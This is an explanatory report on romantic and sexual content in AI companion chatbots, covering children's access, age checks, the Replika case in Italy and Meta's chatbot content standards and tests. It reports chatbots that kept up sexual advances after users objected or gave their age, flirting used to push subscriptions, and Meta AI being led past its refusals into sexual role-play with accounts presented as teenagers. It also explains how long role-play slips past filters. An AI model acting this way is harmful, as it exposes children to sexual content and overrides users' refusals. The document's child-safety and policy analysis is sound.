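# Romantic and Sexual Content in AI Companion Chatbots: Children's Access, Age Checks and the Law

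## What AI companions are and how sexual content enters them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets for an ongoing personal relationship. The chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and the user returns to the same character for weeks or months. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that companies market these products for friendship, emotional support and romance, and as a remedy for loneliness. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose tool for answering questions and doing tasks. But people also confide in assistants, which makes it hard to count companion users or write laws about companions.

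Many AI companions will flirt, and some will write explicit scenes or produce sexual pictures. Much of this is lawful for adults. Children use the same apps, so a service that permits sexual content needs a way to tell how old its users are. In the third quarter of 2025, the four companies that eSafety questioned (Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) relied on app store ratings, the ages users gave, or both.

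### From language model to character

An AI companion is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model has no name or past of its own, so the developer supplies them in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The instructions might set the companion's name, job, way of speaking and relationship to the user, which together form its persona. On some services, users write much of this text themselves. Nomi lets customers fill in a companion's backstory, inclinations, appearance, preferences and boundaries, and Character.AI lets adults talk to characters they have designed, within limits.

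A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the service has to store old messages, or short notes drawn from them, and feed the relevant ones back in when the user returns. This lets a companion bring up a user's sick dog a week later, or continue a romance from where it left off.

In a typical exchange, the user types a message, and a filter may check it. The software combines the persona instructions, the stored memories, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text, and the model writes a continuation. Another filter may check the reply before it reaches the screen. If the companion sends pictures, an image model has to generate them, and that model needs its own filters.

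Companies also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples so that it behaves in a certain way. All four companies in eSafety's inquiry took more than half of their models from elsewhere. Chub AI used only models that members of open-source platforms had fine-tuned and shared, and it trained 56% of them further. About two thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial products. Character.AI had built a third of its models itself, and Chai had built 44%. As eSafety points out, a company that borrows a model may not know what text or images it was trained on. The company can still fine-tune the model again and filter what users type and what they receive.

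### Where a service can let sexual content in or keep it out

Developers can start limiting sexual content in the training data. A model trained on a lot of erotic fiction will readily write it, so a developer can remove such text before training with a classifier, a model that labels text or images so that software can block them. Chai and Character.AI both reported doing this for their own text models. But an image model trained on innocent pictures of children and, separately, on adult pornography may still be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse material.

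Fine-tuning can make a model more or less likely to produce sexual content. Character.AI gave under-18s a model with extra safety training, while Chai scored its models on how often they produced pornographic replies and used the score to reduce them. After fine-tuning, persona instructions further shape how a companion replies. After September 2025, Nomi added a hidden instruction to every companion's "Boundaries" section telling it to reject sexual material involving children. It already blocked certain keywords to prevent users from creating characters who presented as minors. An instruction in a prompt constrains the model less than it may seem to, because the model receives it as text alongside everything the user has written.

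Some services, including Chai and Chub AI, let users turn on or off what the industry calls "not safe for work" material, meaning sexual and otherwise explicit content. This setting protects a child only if the company knows that the user is a child.

Companies also filter the messages users send and the replies they receive. When Chai's software flagged a user's message as inappropriate, it passed the conversation to a different model trained to reply that the message was out of bounds. Character.AI filtered sexual material from replies for all users, more strictly for under-18s, and showed a warning when the filter removed something. Messages and replies need separate checks because a model can give an explicit reply to an innocuous message or decline an explicit one.

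Long role-play makes these safeguards less reliable. A classifier can usually judge a single question to an assistant by itself, because the request and its purpose appear together, but the meaning of a line in a story depends on what came before. A user may establish near the start that a character is a minor and never mention it again, so that a passage a hundred messages later looks like a scene between adults to any filter that checks only the latest message. A filter that rereads the whole conversation costs more to run, and one that relies on the companion's stored notes may miss the character's age because the notes no longer include it. Stories also escalate gradually, so no single message looks like a breach. The model itself is trained to continue the text in front of it, and after several hundred romantic messages the most likely continuation is more romance.

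Small filter errors also add up over a long conversation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter catches 99% of the replies it should block, and that a long role-play produces 200 such replies. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A stricter filter may block more harmless replies. If it wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will interrupt a harmless story of 500 replies about 39% of the time. Real misses are not independent, because wording that gets past a filter once will probably get past it again, so these calculations show only that errors become more likely as conversations get longer. Better estimates would need real error rates, which are hard to obtain. When eSafety asked for them, Chub AI had none and Nomi had stopped recording them. Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said that its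 monitoring methods did not produce such a figure.

This is why some people who work on child safety want testers to examine whole conversations. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety education group that works with Irish schools, argues for this with the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. The habit can be unacceptable even if every reply is acceptable. The example concerns emotional reliance, but the same reasoning applies to a flirtation that builds over a month.

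### Four kinds of content

Romantic content, such as declarations of love, jealousy or a pretend marriage, is the mildest kind and falls outside the usual definitions of pornography. eSafety's definition, for instance, covers sexual activity, certain nudity and "high-impact text-based sexual content", but not a companion telling a 13-year-old that it loves her. A rule about explicit content would not cover that conversation, so a lawmaker who objects to it has to regulate the companion itself.

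Sexual text is explicit writing, including role-play with the user. Australia counts the more explicit kind as pornography and bars services from giving under-18s access to it. Other countries wrote their rules with pictures and video in mind and have been slower to address text.

Sexual images of adults fall more clearly under existing pornography law, and a regulator's power over a chatbot can depend on whether the chatbot can generate them. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a guide from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. The law also treats sexual images of invented adults differently from sexual images of real people who did not consent to them. Making images of the second kind is now called nudification.

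The legality of romance, sexual text and sexual images of adults depends mostly on who the user is. Sexual material depicting children is regulated for what it shows, so a service could verify that every customer is over 18 and still break the law. Australia's definition covers images, video and text, including AI-generated material, but countries differ on how they treat text and drawings.

### The options open to a service

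A company that runs a companion has five broad choices, and some companies combine them:

- Produce no sexual content for any user.
- Give minors a separate model with tighter limits.
- Exclude minors altogether.
- Admit only adults who have verified their age.
- Rely on a check by the app store or the device.

A service can do without knowing its users' ages only if it produces no sexual content for anyone, and it then loses the adults who came for that content. Excluding minors differs from admitting only verified adults in how the service treats a user of unknown age. A service that excludes minors typically lets that person in until something suggests they are a child, whereas a service for verified adults keeps them out until they prove they are an adult. Mistakes under the first policy therefore affect mostly children, while those under the second affect mostly adults who cannot or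 will not show a document.

In 2025 Character.AI filtered sexual material for everyone and ran a separate under-18 version with a narrower set of characters, and in early 2026 it ended chat for Australian minors. Relying on an app store to control access by age works only as well as the store's controls. Apple's age controls in Australia, for example, worked only where a parent had switched them on, until the company announced tighter checks for adult-rated apps in February 2026. Chub AI instead blocked its service in Australia altogether on 1 October 2025.

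### How many children use companions

In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, a sample it describes as demographically representative. It found that 79% had ever used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion, which would be about 200,000 of the country's roughly 2.5 million children of that age. Character.AI was the most popular companion, used by 5%, followed by Chai (1%), Chub AI (0.4%) and Nomi (0.3%). In the previous four weeks, 66% had used an assistant or companion and 4% had used a companion.

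Other surveys give figures several times as high. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The polling firm Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the main results. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026 and published the findings in November.

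| Survey | Ages | What counted as companion use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, 2026 | 10–17 | Ever using an AI companion, as distinct from an assistant | 8% |
| Ofcom, November 2026, as reported by Children of the Digital Age | 8–17 | Using any chatbot for company or as someone to talk to | 9% of chatbot users |
| Gallup, November 2026, as reported by Gault | 15–22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
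| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17 | Ever using "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with" | 72% |

The gap between 8% and 72% is too large for age or timing to explain. Common Sense Media ran its survey a year earlier, when fewer young people used AI of any kind, which should have made its figure lower. Its respondents were older, but even if no Australian under 13 had ever used an AI companion, the rate among those aged 13 to 17 would be only about 13%. Differences between the countries may explain some of the remaining gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked.

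Common Sense Media told respondents not to count homework helpers, image generators or voice assistants. But its examples of companion use, shown in slides by Michael Robb, began with chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could fairly say they had used a companion. WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship* reported that the researchers said young people were using ChatGPT and Claude in the same way as the dedicated apps. The survey's 72% figure also includes anyone who tried a companion once; The Christian Post's *72 percent of teens are using AI companions as advocates raise concern* gives 52% for those who used one at least a few times a month. Neither figure measures flirting, though the headline of Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* might suggest otherwise.

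In the Australian survey, the share of children who use AI companions depends heavily on the definition. Of the children who had used either sort of chatbot, 54% had done so for what eSafety classed as "companion-type purposes", or about 43% of all the children surveyed. That class is broad, since it includes asking for advice about physical health. The share falls to about 17% if it includes only children who chatted about their feelings or the challenges in their lives, and to 8% if "companion" means a type of product rather than a way of using one.

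Ofcom's 9% also needs careful reading, because it is a share of chatbot users. They made up 81% of the children online, so the figure is roughly 7% of the whole group. A separate Ofcom report from earlier in 2026, covered by DIGIT, found that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", although only 56% said they used AI at all. It seems unlikely that companionship use shrank while chatbot use grew so fast. Many children in the earlier report did not appear to distinguish between AI tools, which makes any answer sensitive to the question's wording.

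Another of Ofcom's November findings may matter more for sexual content. According to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026), just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person. Explicit scenes on companion apps develop through role-play, though most of what these teenagers do may be innocent. A teenager who enjoys acting out stories may not think of it as seeking company.

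Gallup's 33% comes closer to measuring relationships, but its sample includes people up to age 22, so it is little guide to children in particular. Press accounts have made the figure even less clear. Gault writes both that a third of respondents "had an AI companion" and that a third had used AI as one, which a person can do without having one. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar proportion from the Christian youth organisation Young Life, whose survey in 11 countries also included young adults.

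Most American figures for younger children count chatbots and companions together, so they are comparable to the Australian 79%, not the 8%. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a newer Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, though most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

Evidence on sexual use is thinner. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that one in ten British people aged 18 to 24 reported intimate or sexual interactions with a companion, but that figure does not cover children. Eva Telzer, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told CBS News that her research had found teenagers using AI to explore their sexuality, but she did not say how many. According to eSafety, 2% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had accessed a companion app meant for adults, which would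 be about 50,000 children. This is the closest there is to a count of children who could reach such material, but it does not measure how many had a sexual conversation there.

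## Replika and the Italian data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), was the first regulator to act against an AI companion. It blocked Replika in February 2023 and later fined the app's developer €5 million. Because the Garante enforces privacy law rather than rules on pornography, it had to base its case against the flirtatious chatbot on duties about personal data.

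Luka, a San Francisco company, runs Replika. Users can set up their companion as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor, and Luka advertised the app as a way to lift one's mood, calm anxiety and look for love. Basic conversation was free, but erotic role-play required a subscription, sold for $19.99 a month or as a longer plan (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, puts the share of users in a romantic relationship with their Replika at roughly half.

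### The block of February 2023

The Garante acted after press reports of tests on the app. Its president signed an emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, which took effect as soon as Luka received it. Users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The app did not block users who then declared that they were minors, and the chatbot kept giving them replies that the Garante considered plainly unsuitable for children. Users had also complained in app store reviews about sexual content. The Garante thought the app's wellbeing claims made things worse, because an app that affects people's moods carries more risk for fragile users.

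Luka's age rules for Replika were inconsistent. The app stores rated the app for people over 17, while its terms of service banned children under 13 and let older minors join with a parent's permission. Luka later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

The order barred Luka from processing the data of anyone in Italy, including adults, because the app had no way to tell adults from children. Luka had 20 days to reply and, according to De Freitas and colleagues, risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

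### What Luka removed and what it restored

Luka blocked Replika in Italy. It also switched off erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, though the Garante had not asked it to do so. Companions that had answered sexual messages with sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

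On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier versions of their companions, including erotic role-play. New customers could not use erotic role-play. This rule was poorly suited to protecting children because it depended on when users had joined, not on their age. Luka put its new age question on the registration pages, which children with existing accounts had already completed. For those children, the main obstacle to erotic role-play was the price of a subscription.

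In June 2023 Luka offered to reopen in Italy on stricter terms, with a free version and a paid one that would be romantic but not sexual. It argued that taking card details would serve as a further age check. The Garante suspended its block on 22 June on the condition that Luka rewrite its privacy policy, make it easy for users to exercise their data rights, ask for a date of birth at registration, and stop people who failed that check from immediately entering a different date. Luka also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. None of the conditions prohibited sexual content for adults.

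These conditions also required only a weak age check. Users declared their own date of birth and nobody verified it, though Luka called this an "age verification system". The Garante asked for a plan for a stronger check, and suggested software that would look for signs in the conversation that the user was a child.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply. The Garante decided the case in April 2025 and announced the result in May. The published decision omits the amount of the fine, but the European Data Protection Board reports it as €5 million in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. Luka has appealed, and no court appears to have published a ruling yet.

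### How privacy law came to require an age check

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has no general rule requiring online services to find out how old their users are. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, derived one from broader duties and set out the reasoning in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*.

The GDPR covers a foreign company with no European office if it offers its service to people in the EU. Luka proved that it had done so when it told the Garante that it had promptly cut off users in Italy. The law's data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Luka said its purpose was to serve adults, so any data it held about a child was more than it needed.

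The GDPR also requires companies to build safeguards into a service from the design stage, in proportion to the risk. Here the risk was high because the technology was new, the conversations were intimate and the users might include children under 13. A company that says it excludes minors but does nothing to keep them out has not met that duty. The Garante accepted that Europe had no agreed standard for age checks, but said this did not excuse Luka from checking users' ages.

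The Garante treated sexual messages to children as the danger that made safeguards necessary, but did not find that such a message breaks the GDPR in itself. The 2023 order had also cited Article 9, which restricts the use of sensitive data, including information about a person's sex life. The Garante left Article 9 out of the formal charges, although it is more directly relevant to erotic chat than any other article in the GDPR.

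For each use of personal data, a company needs one of six legal grounds, which include consent, a contract with the user and the company's own legitimate interests. The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify its grounds. Luka's privacy policy mentioned some in general terms without matching them to particular uses, and it gave none for using data to develop the language model. The Garante left the question of whether any ground could exist to a separate investigation. For children, it had already ruled out a contract as the ground in 2023, because minors cannot make a contract of this kind under Italian law. It also found that the policy fell short on transparency. For example, the policy was available only in English and did not say how long Luka kept data.

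The Garante had accused Luka of breaking the rules on children's consent, but it dropped this charge on the ground that Replika was not offered to minors. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of service it had cited in 2023, which admitted teenagers who had a parent's permission. The Garante's argument for an age check depended on the same premise. If Replika had been open to 15-year-olds, their data would not have been excessive for its purpose, and the Garante would have needed a different argument. Since Luka never answered the charges, its appeal may be the first real test of this reasoning.

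### Why privacy law is a weak tool against sexual content

The case shows that a regulator can use privacy law to shut down a service quickly, but getting the service to check ages properly took much longer. Twenty-six months after the block, the Garante's technicians found that Luka's age check was still deficient. The delay after a failed attempt did not work reliably, Luka did not follow up when a user's stated age changed, and the software reacted only when users said outright that they were children. Even then, it only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems.

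A company may also be able to move its case to another country's regulator. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged breaches, including the lack of an age check on ChatGPT. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine without considering whether ChatGPT should have checked ages. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its EU base in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that the Garante should have passed the whole file to Ireland because it had not reached a decision by then.

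Luka had tried a similar defence, claiming a base in the Netherlands, but it gave neither a company name nor an address, and the Garante rejected the claim. A company with a real European office would be harder for the Garante to act against. This is less of a problem for emergency orders, because the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when the need is urgent. The Garante could probably still impose a block like that of February 2023, but it might not be able to follow it with a fine.

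Privacy law regulates what a company does with data, but the complaint about Replika was mostly about what the chatbot said. The Garante's argument for an age check worked because Luka claimed to serve only adults. The GDPR offers little basis for deciding whether a companion should make sexual advances to an adult who wanted a friend.

### Complaints of unwanted advances

Many Replika users had that experience. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the US Google Play store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept only those that software classified as negative, which left 35,105. They then used a language model to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour. The researchers read these, rejected 240 as misidentified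 and analysed the other 800.

Of the 800 complaints, 177 described a chatbot that persisted after the user had objected. Another 106 concerned either sexual pictures the user had not requested or demands for pictures of the user. In 85, safeguards failed, and the advances continued after people had marked replies down, told the companion to stop, or chosen a "friend" or "sibling" setting. The largest group, 317, gave too little detail to classify.

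Another 93 complaints accused Luka of using sex to sell subscriptions. In some, the companion started flirting or sent a blurred picture, and the app then asked for payment. Luka had told the Garante that all adult content was behind a paywall, where minors could not reach it. If these reviews are accurate, the paywall blocked the explicit material, but people who had never paid still received the advances and pictures that advertised it.

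The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's product decisions contributed to them. Complaints became more common as Luka moved from scripted replies to language models. They rose again around September 2022, when companions could first send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of reviews that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. Other things changed over the same period, including press coverage, so this evidence is only suggestive.

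The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of all the reviews collected, but that share is a poor estimate of how often unwanted advances happened. Most users never write a review, and the researchers checked only the reviews that the language model had flagged, so they may have missed some complaints. They also could not see the conversations. The reviews are better evidence of the kinds of failure that occurred than of their frequency. An age check would not have prevented the advances that adult reviewers reported.

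### Distress after the 2023 change

Removing the sexual content hurt a different group of users. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, and compared those written before and after 3 February. Posts that software classed as negative rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The total number of posts containing terms linked to poor mental health rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and the number mentioning a refund from 3 to 321.

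To rule out a seasonal effect, the researchers made the same comparison for early 2022 and found no similar rise in negativity. They found none after a different Replika update in June 2023 either. The software often mislabelled posts as sad, but a good number of people did express grief. The researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 tied it to the loss of the companion.

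The mental health result needs more caution. Although the increase was fivefold, more than 99% of the later posts contained none of the terms. People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, and those who were upset had the most reason to post. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish cause.

In one experiment, 320 users of various AI companions imagined an update to their companion and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn. Those who imagined that it had turned cold averaged 51. If the company also let them go back to the old version, the average was 39, still well above the 8 among people told that nothing had changed. This suggests that Luka's partial restoration would have eased users' distress without removing it. The participants were only imagining a loss, though, and may have misjudged how they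 would feel.

The same team surveyed Replika users and found unusually strong attachment. One group of 101 users, recruited through Reddit, rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite app, car or brand, but less than losing a pet. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, so neither represents users in general.

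Later work suggests that the reaction was not limited to Replika or to erotic role-play. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists 30 occasions on which companion services changed or broke off, and analyses Reddit discussions of 19 of them. It compares what people wrote with a statistical estimate of what they would have written without the change, based partly on other data series that the change should not have affected. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief all rose immediately. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) adds that several of these reactions were worse where the change disrupted the relationship more severely or the company gave users less support through it. The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that users grieve when so much changes at once that they no longer recognise the companion as the same one.

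### Reviews of the wider research

*Potential and pitfalls of romantic Artificial Intelligence (AI) companions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 articles found by searching five academic databases. The articles describe benefits including emotional connection, a sense of support, personal growth and a sexual outlet. The drawbacks include over-reliance, manipulation by the chatbot, shame, misuse of personal data, damage to human relationships, distress after sudden updates and early exposure to sexual content. The review lists the effects that researchers have reported, but such a list cannot show how common each effect is or whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

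Andree Hartanto, one of its authors, declined to give a general verdict when Jones asked him whether the benefits outweighed the harms for *Seeking romance with a companion chatbot*, an August 2026 article from Singapore Management University. He said it depended on the user, the design and the safeguards, and that some harms might emerge only over time. Few studies are designed to detect such harms. According to RC Trust's *only time will tell*, Pi and Hunter reviewed 17 long-term studies of AI companionship and found that few tracked how users' behaviour or wellbeing changed between the start and the end.

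Romantic use of chatbots among adults may be fairly common. Statement's *Frustrated Young Couples Turn to AI Romantic Partners* reports a survey by two American research institutes, which found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that played a committed partner. More than half of the users surveyed hid this at least partly from their real partner, which suggests how much surveys on the subject depend on respondents' candour.

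### Evidence about minors

Almost none of this research concerns children. In the surveys and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the average age of participants ranged from 31 to 52. The Reddit studies count posts by people whose ages are mostly unknown. The most direct evidence comes from the 800 complaints about Replika, 21 of which were by people who identified themselves as minors, including one who said they were in elementary school. Some reviewers reported that the sexual role-play continued after they had given their age, which matches what the Garante found.

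It is reasonable to conclude from this that children reached sexual conversations on Replika, that some of them disliked it, and that telling the chatbot their age did not reliably end the conversations. The 21 reviews do not show how many children had these conversations, what share of minors they made up, or what share of them were upset. Reviewers seldom give their age, and a teenager who had sought out such a conversation would have had little reason to complain about it.

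The effects on children are also unknown. The adult findings give some reason to expect that a teenager attached to a companion would suffer if a service suddenly shut them out, but these studies did not measure it. Getting their old companion back helped adults, but a service that is deliberately excluding minors cannot offer them that. Researchers could not ethically assign children to sexual conversations to study the effects. Testers have instead registered accounts as children, which can show what a chatbot will say to a 13-year-old but not how it would affect a real child.

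## Meta's written rules on romantic conversation with children

In early 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal ran tests of this kind on the chatbots of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and found them having explicit conversations that Meta's rules forbade. That August, Reuters obtained the internal rules for those chatbots, which allowed them to have romantic conversations with children.

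### The tests of early 2025

Meta's apps include an assistant, Meta AI, and tools for building personas that other users can talk to. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations with the assistant and these personas over several months. The reporters posed as users of different ages. They registered some Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, and in some chats a reporter posing as a child began by giving an age and school grade.

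Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with these accounts and routinely worked the user's age into the story. It often refused at first or tried to steer the user towards something innocent, but the reporters regularly got past this with little effort. It behaved the same way when using voices licensed from celebrities, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent such use. Most of the user-made personas that Meta recommended as popular would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. Some personas presented themselves as children, including one that claimed to be a 12-year-old boy. Another, playing a high-school student, proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of the reporter.

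Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the use was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism is fair about frequency, because the Journal gave no failure rate and its reporters were looking for bad behaviour. But the tests show that a child who wanted such a conversation could probably have had one. Meta's staff had reached a similar conclusion, and one employee wrote in an internal note that Meta AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the user claimed to be 13.

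After seeing the results, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers. This version refused to go beyond kissing. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play with users who said they were underage. This suggests that the fix depended on the account's registered age, not what the user said.

According to the Journal's sources, the behaviour resulted from a product decision. At a hacking conference in 2023, contestants found Meta's chatbot harder to provoke than its rivals, but more boring. Product managers told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, although staff warned that minors could use it. Zuckerberg at first rejected a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers, but in late 2024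 he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from user-made personas. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over.

### What the standards allowed and forbade

The document Reuters obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long and covers Meta AI and the other chatbots on Meta's apps. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it, according to the Reuters story republished in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

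The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children that their bodies were attractive. One example of an acceptable reply was addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule that prohibited chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play.

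Meta therefore forbade explicit acts but allowed romance, roughly as pornography law does. A chatbot could have courted a child for months without breaking the rules. Meta AI was for people aged 13 and over, so the ban on calling a child under 13 sexually desirable mostly protected children who were not supposed to be using it. It is unclear from the passages Reuters published whether a chatbot could describe a 15-year-old that way.

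The standards were specific elsewhere, so these permissions were not the result of vague drafting. The standards told staff to reject requests for nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and for a related request they included a harmless picture to send instead.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies banned both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

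Stone's explanation is possible, since a reviewer could easily miss a few bad examples in 200 pages. But the policies he cited concern sexual content, and it is unclear whether any of them ruled out romance without sex. The teenage version of Meta AI that the company made after the Journal's tests had the same gap, since it allowed romance as far as a kiss. That fix may have brought the product closer to the written rules without changing them.

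### How a rulebook shapes a chatbot

Meta's staff and contractors used the standards to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained its chatbots. Developers typically pay annotators to judge many sample replies. Annotators will disagree about some of them, such as a reply telling a lonely 14-year-old that the chatbot adores her, so the company gives them worked examples. Engineers then fine-tune the model to produce the kind of reply that annotators approved. They can also use the judgements to train classifiers that filter replies, and testers can use the same rules to decide whether the model is ready for release.

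A permissive example can therefore affect every stage. The annotator accepts the flirtatious reply, training does not discourage it, the filter lets it through, and the tester passes it. Internal tests can catch a model that breaks the rules, as Meta's did, but they will not catch a mistake in the rules if testers mark the results by those rules.

The standards included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They therefore set a minimum, but training can teach a model to give minimally acceptable replies habitually. Suppose a 13-year-old flirts with a chatbot and an annotator has to choose between two permitted replies, one that changes the subject and one that flirts back. If annotators tend to prefer the livelier reply, the model will learn to flirt, even though no rule required it. Meta has not said how its annotators chose between acceptable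 replies, so this may not have happened. The risk was greater because Meta's chief executive wanted its chatbots to be less cautious.

Rules for chatbots also differ from the rules social media companies have long written for users' posts. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that a company letting a user post troubling material is different from the company producing it. She said the legal questions were still unanswered, but that the two were clearly different morally and technically.

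### Letters from senators and attorneys general

Politicians responded to both investigations. Three days after the Journal's article, senators told Zuckerberg in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) that they were "appalled" and criticised Meta's decision to loosen its guidelines. A May letter to Meta, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), also cited the Journal's tests. After the Reuters story, Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in 2023, complained in a letter on the U.S. Senate website that Meta had changed its rules only after they became public.

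Later that August, 44 attorneys general warned 13 technology companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children, and singled out Meta, according to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*. By the end of October, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off these chatbots.

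### The New Mexico case

The letters did not bind Meta, but a lawsuit in New Mexico led to a court order. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company in December 2023, before either investigation, and most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. The jury was deciding whether Meta had properly informed young people about the risks of its platforms, so the penalty was not a judgment on what its chatbots said.

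Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. He ruled in August that it had. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes a short finding on chatbots, which relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. He testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and that this is dangerous for users under 18. The finding does not mention the content standards.

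The order was stricter than that finding might suggest. It requires Meta to stop children in New Mexico from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, KSL NewsRadio reported. Because it includes romantic interactions, it covers the conversations that Meta's standards had allowed. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child, which would cover the personas posing as minors that the Journal found.

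The order may not change much soon. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million.

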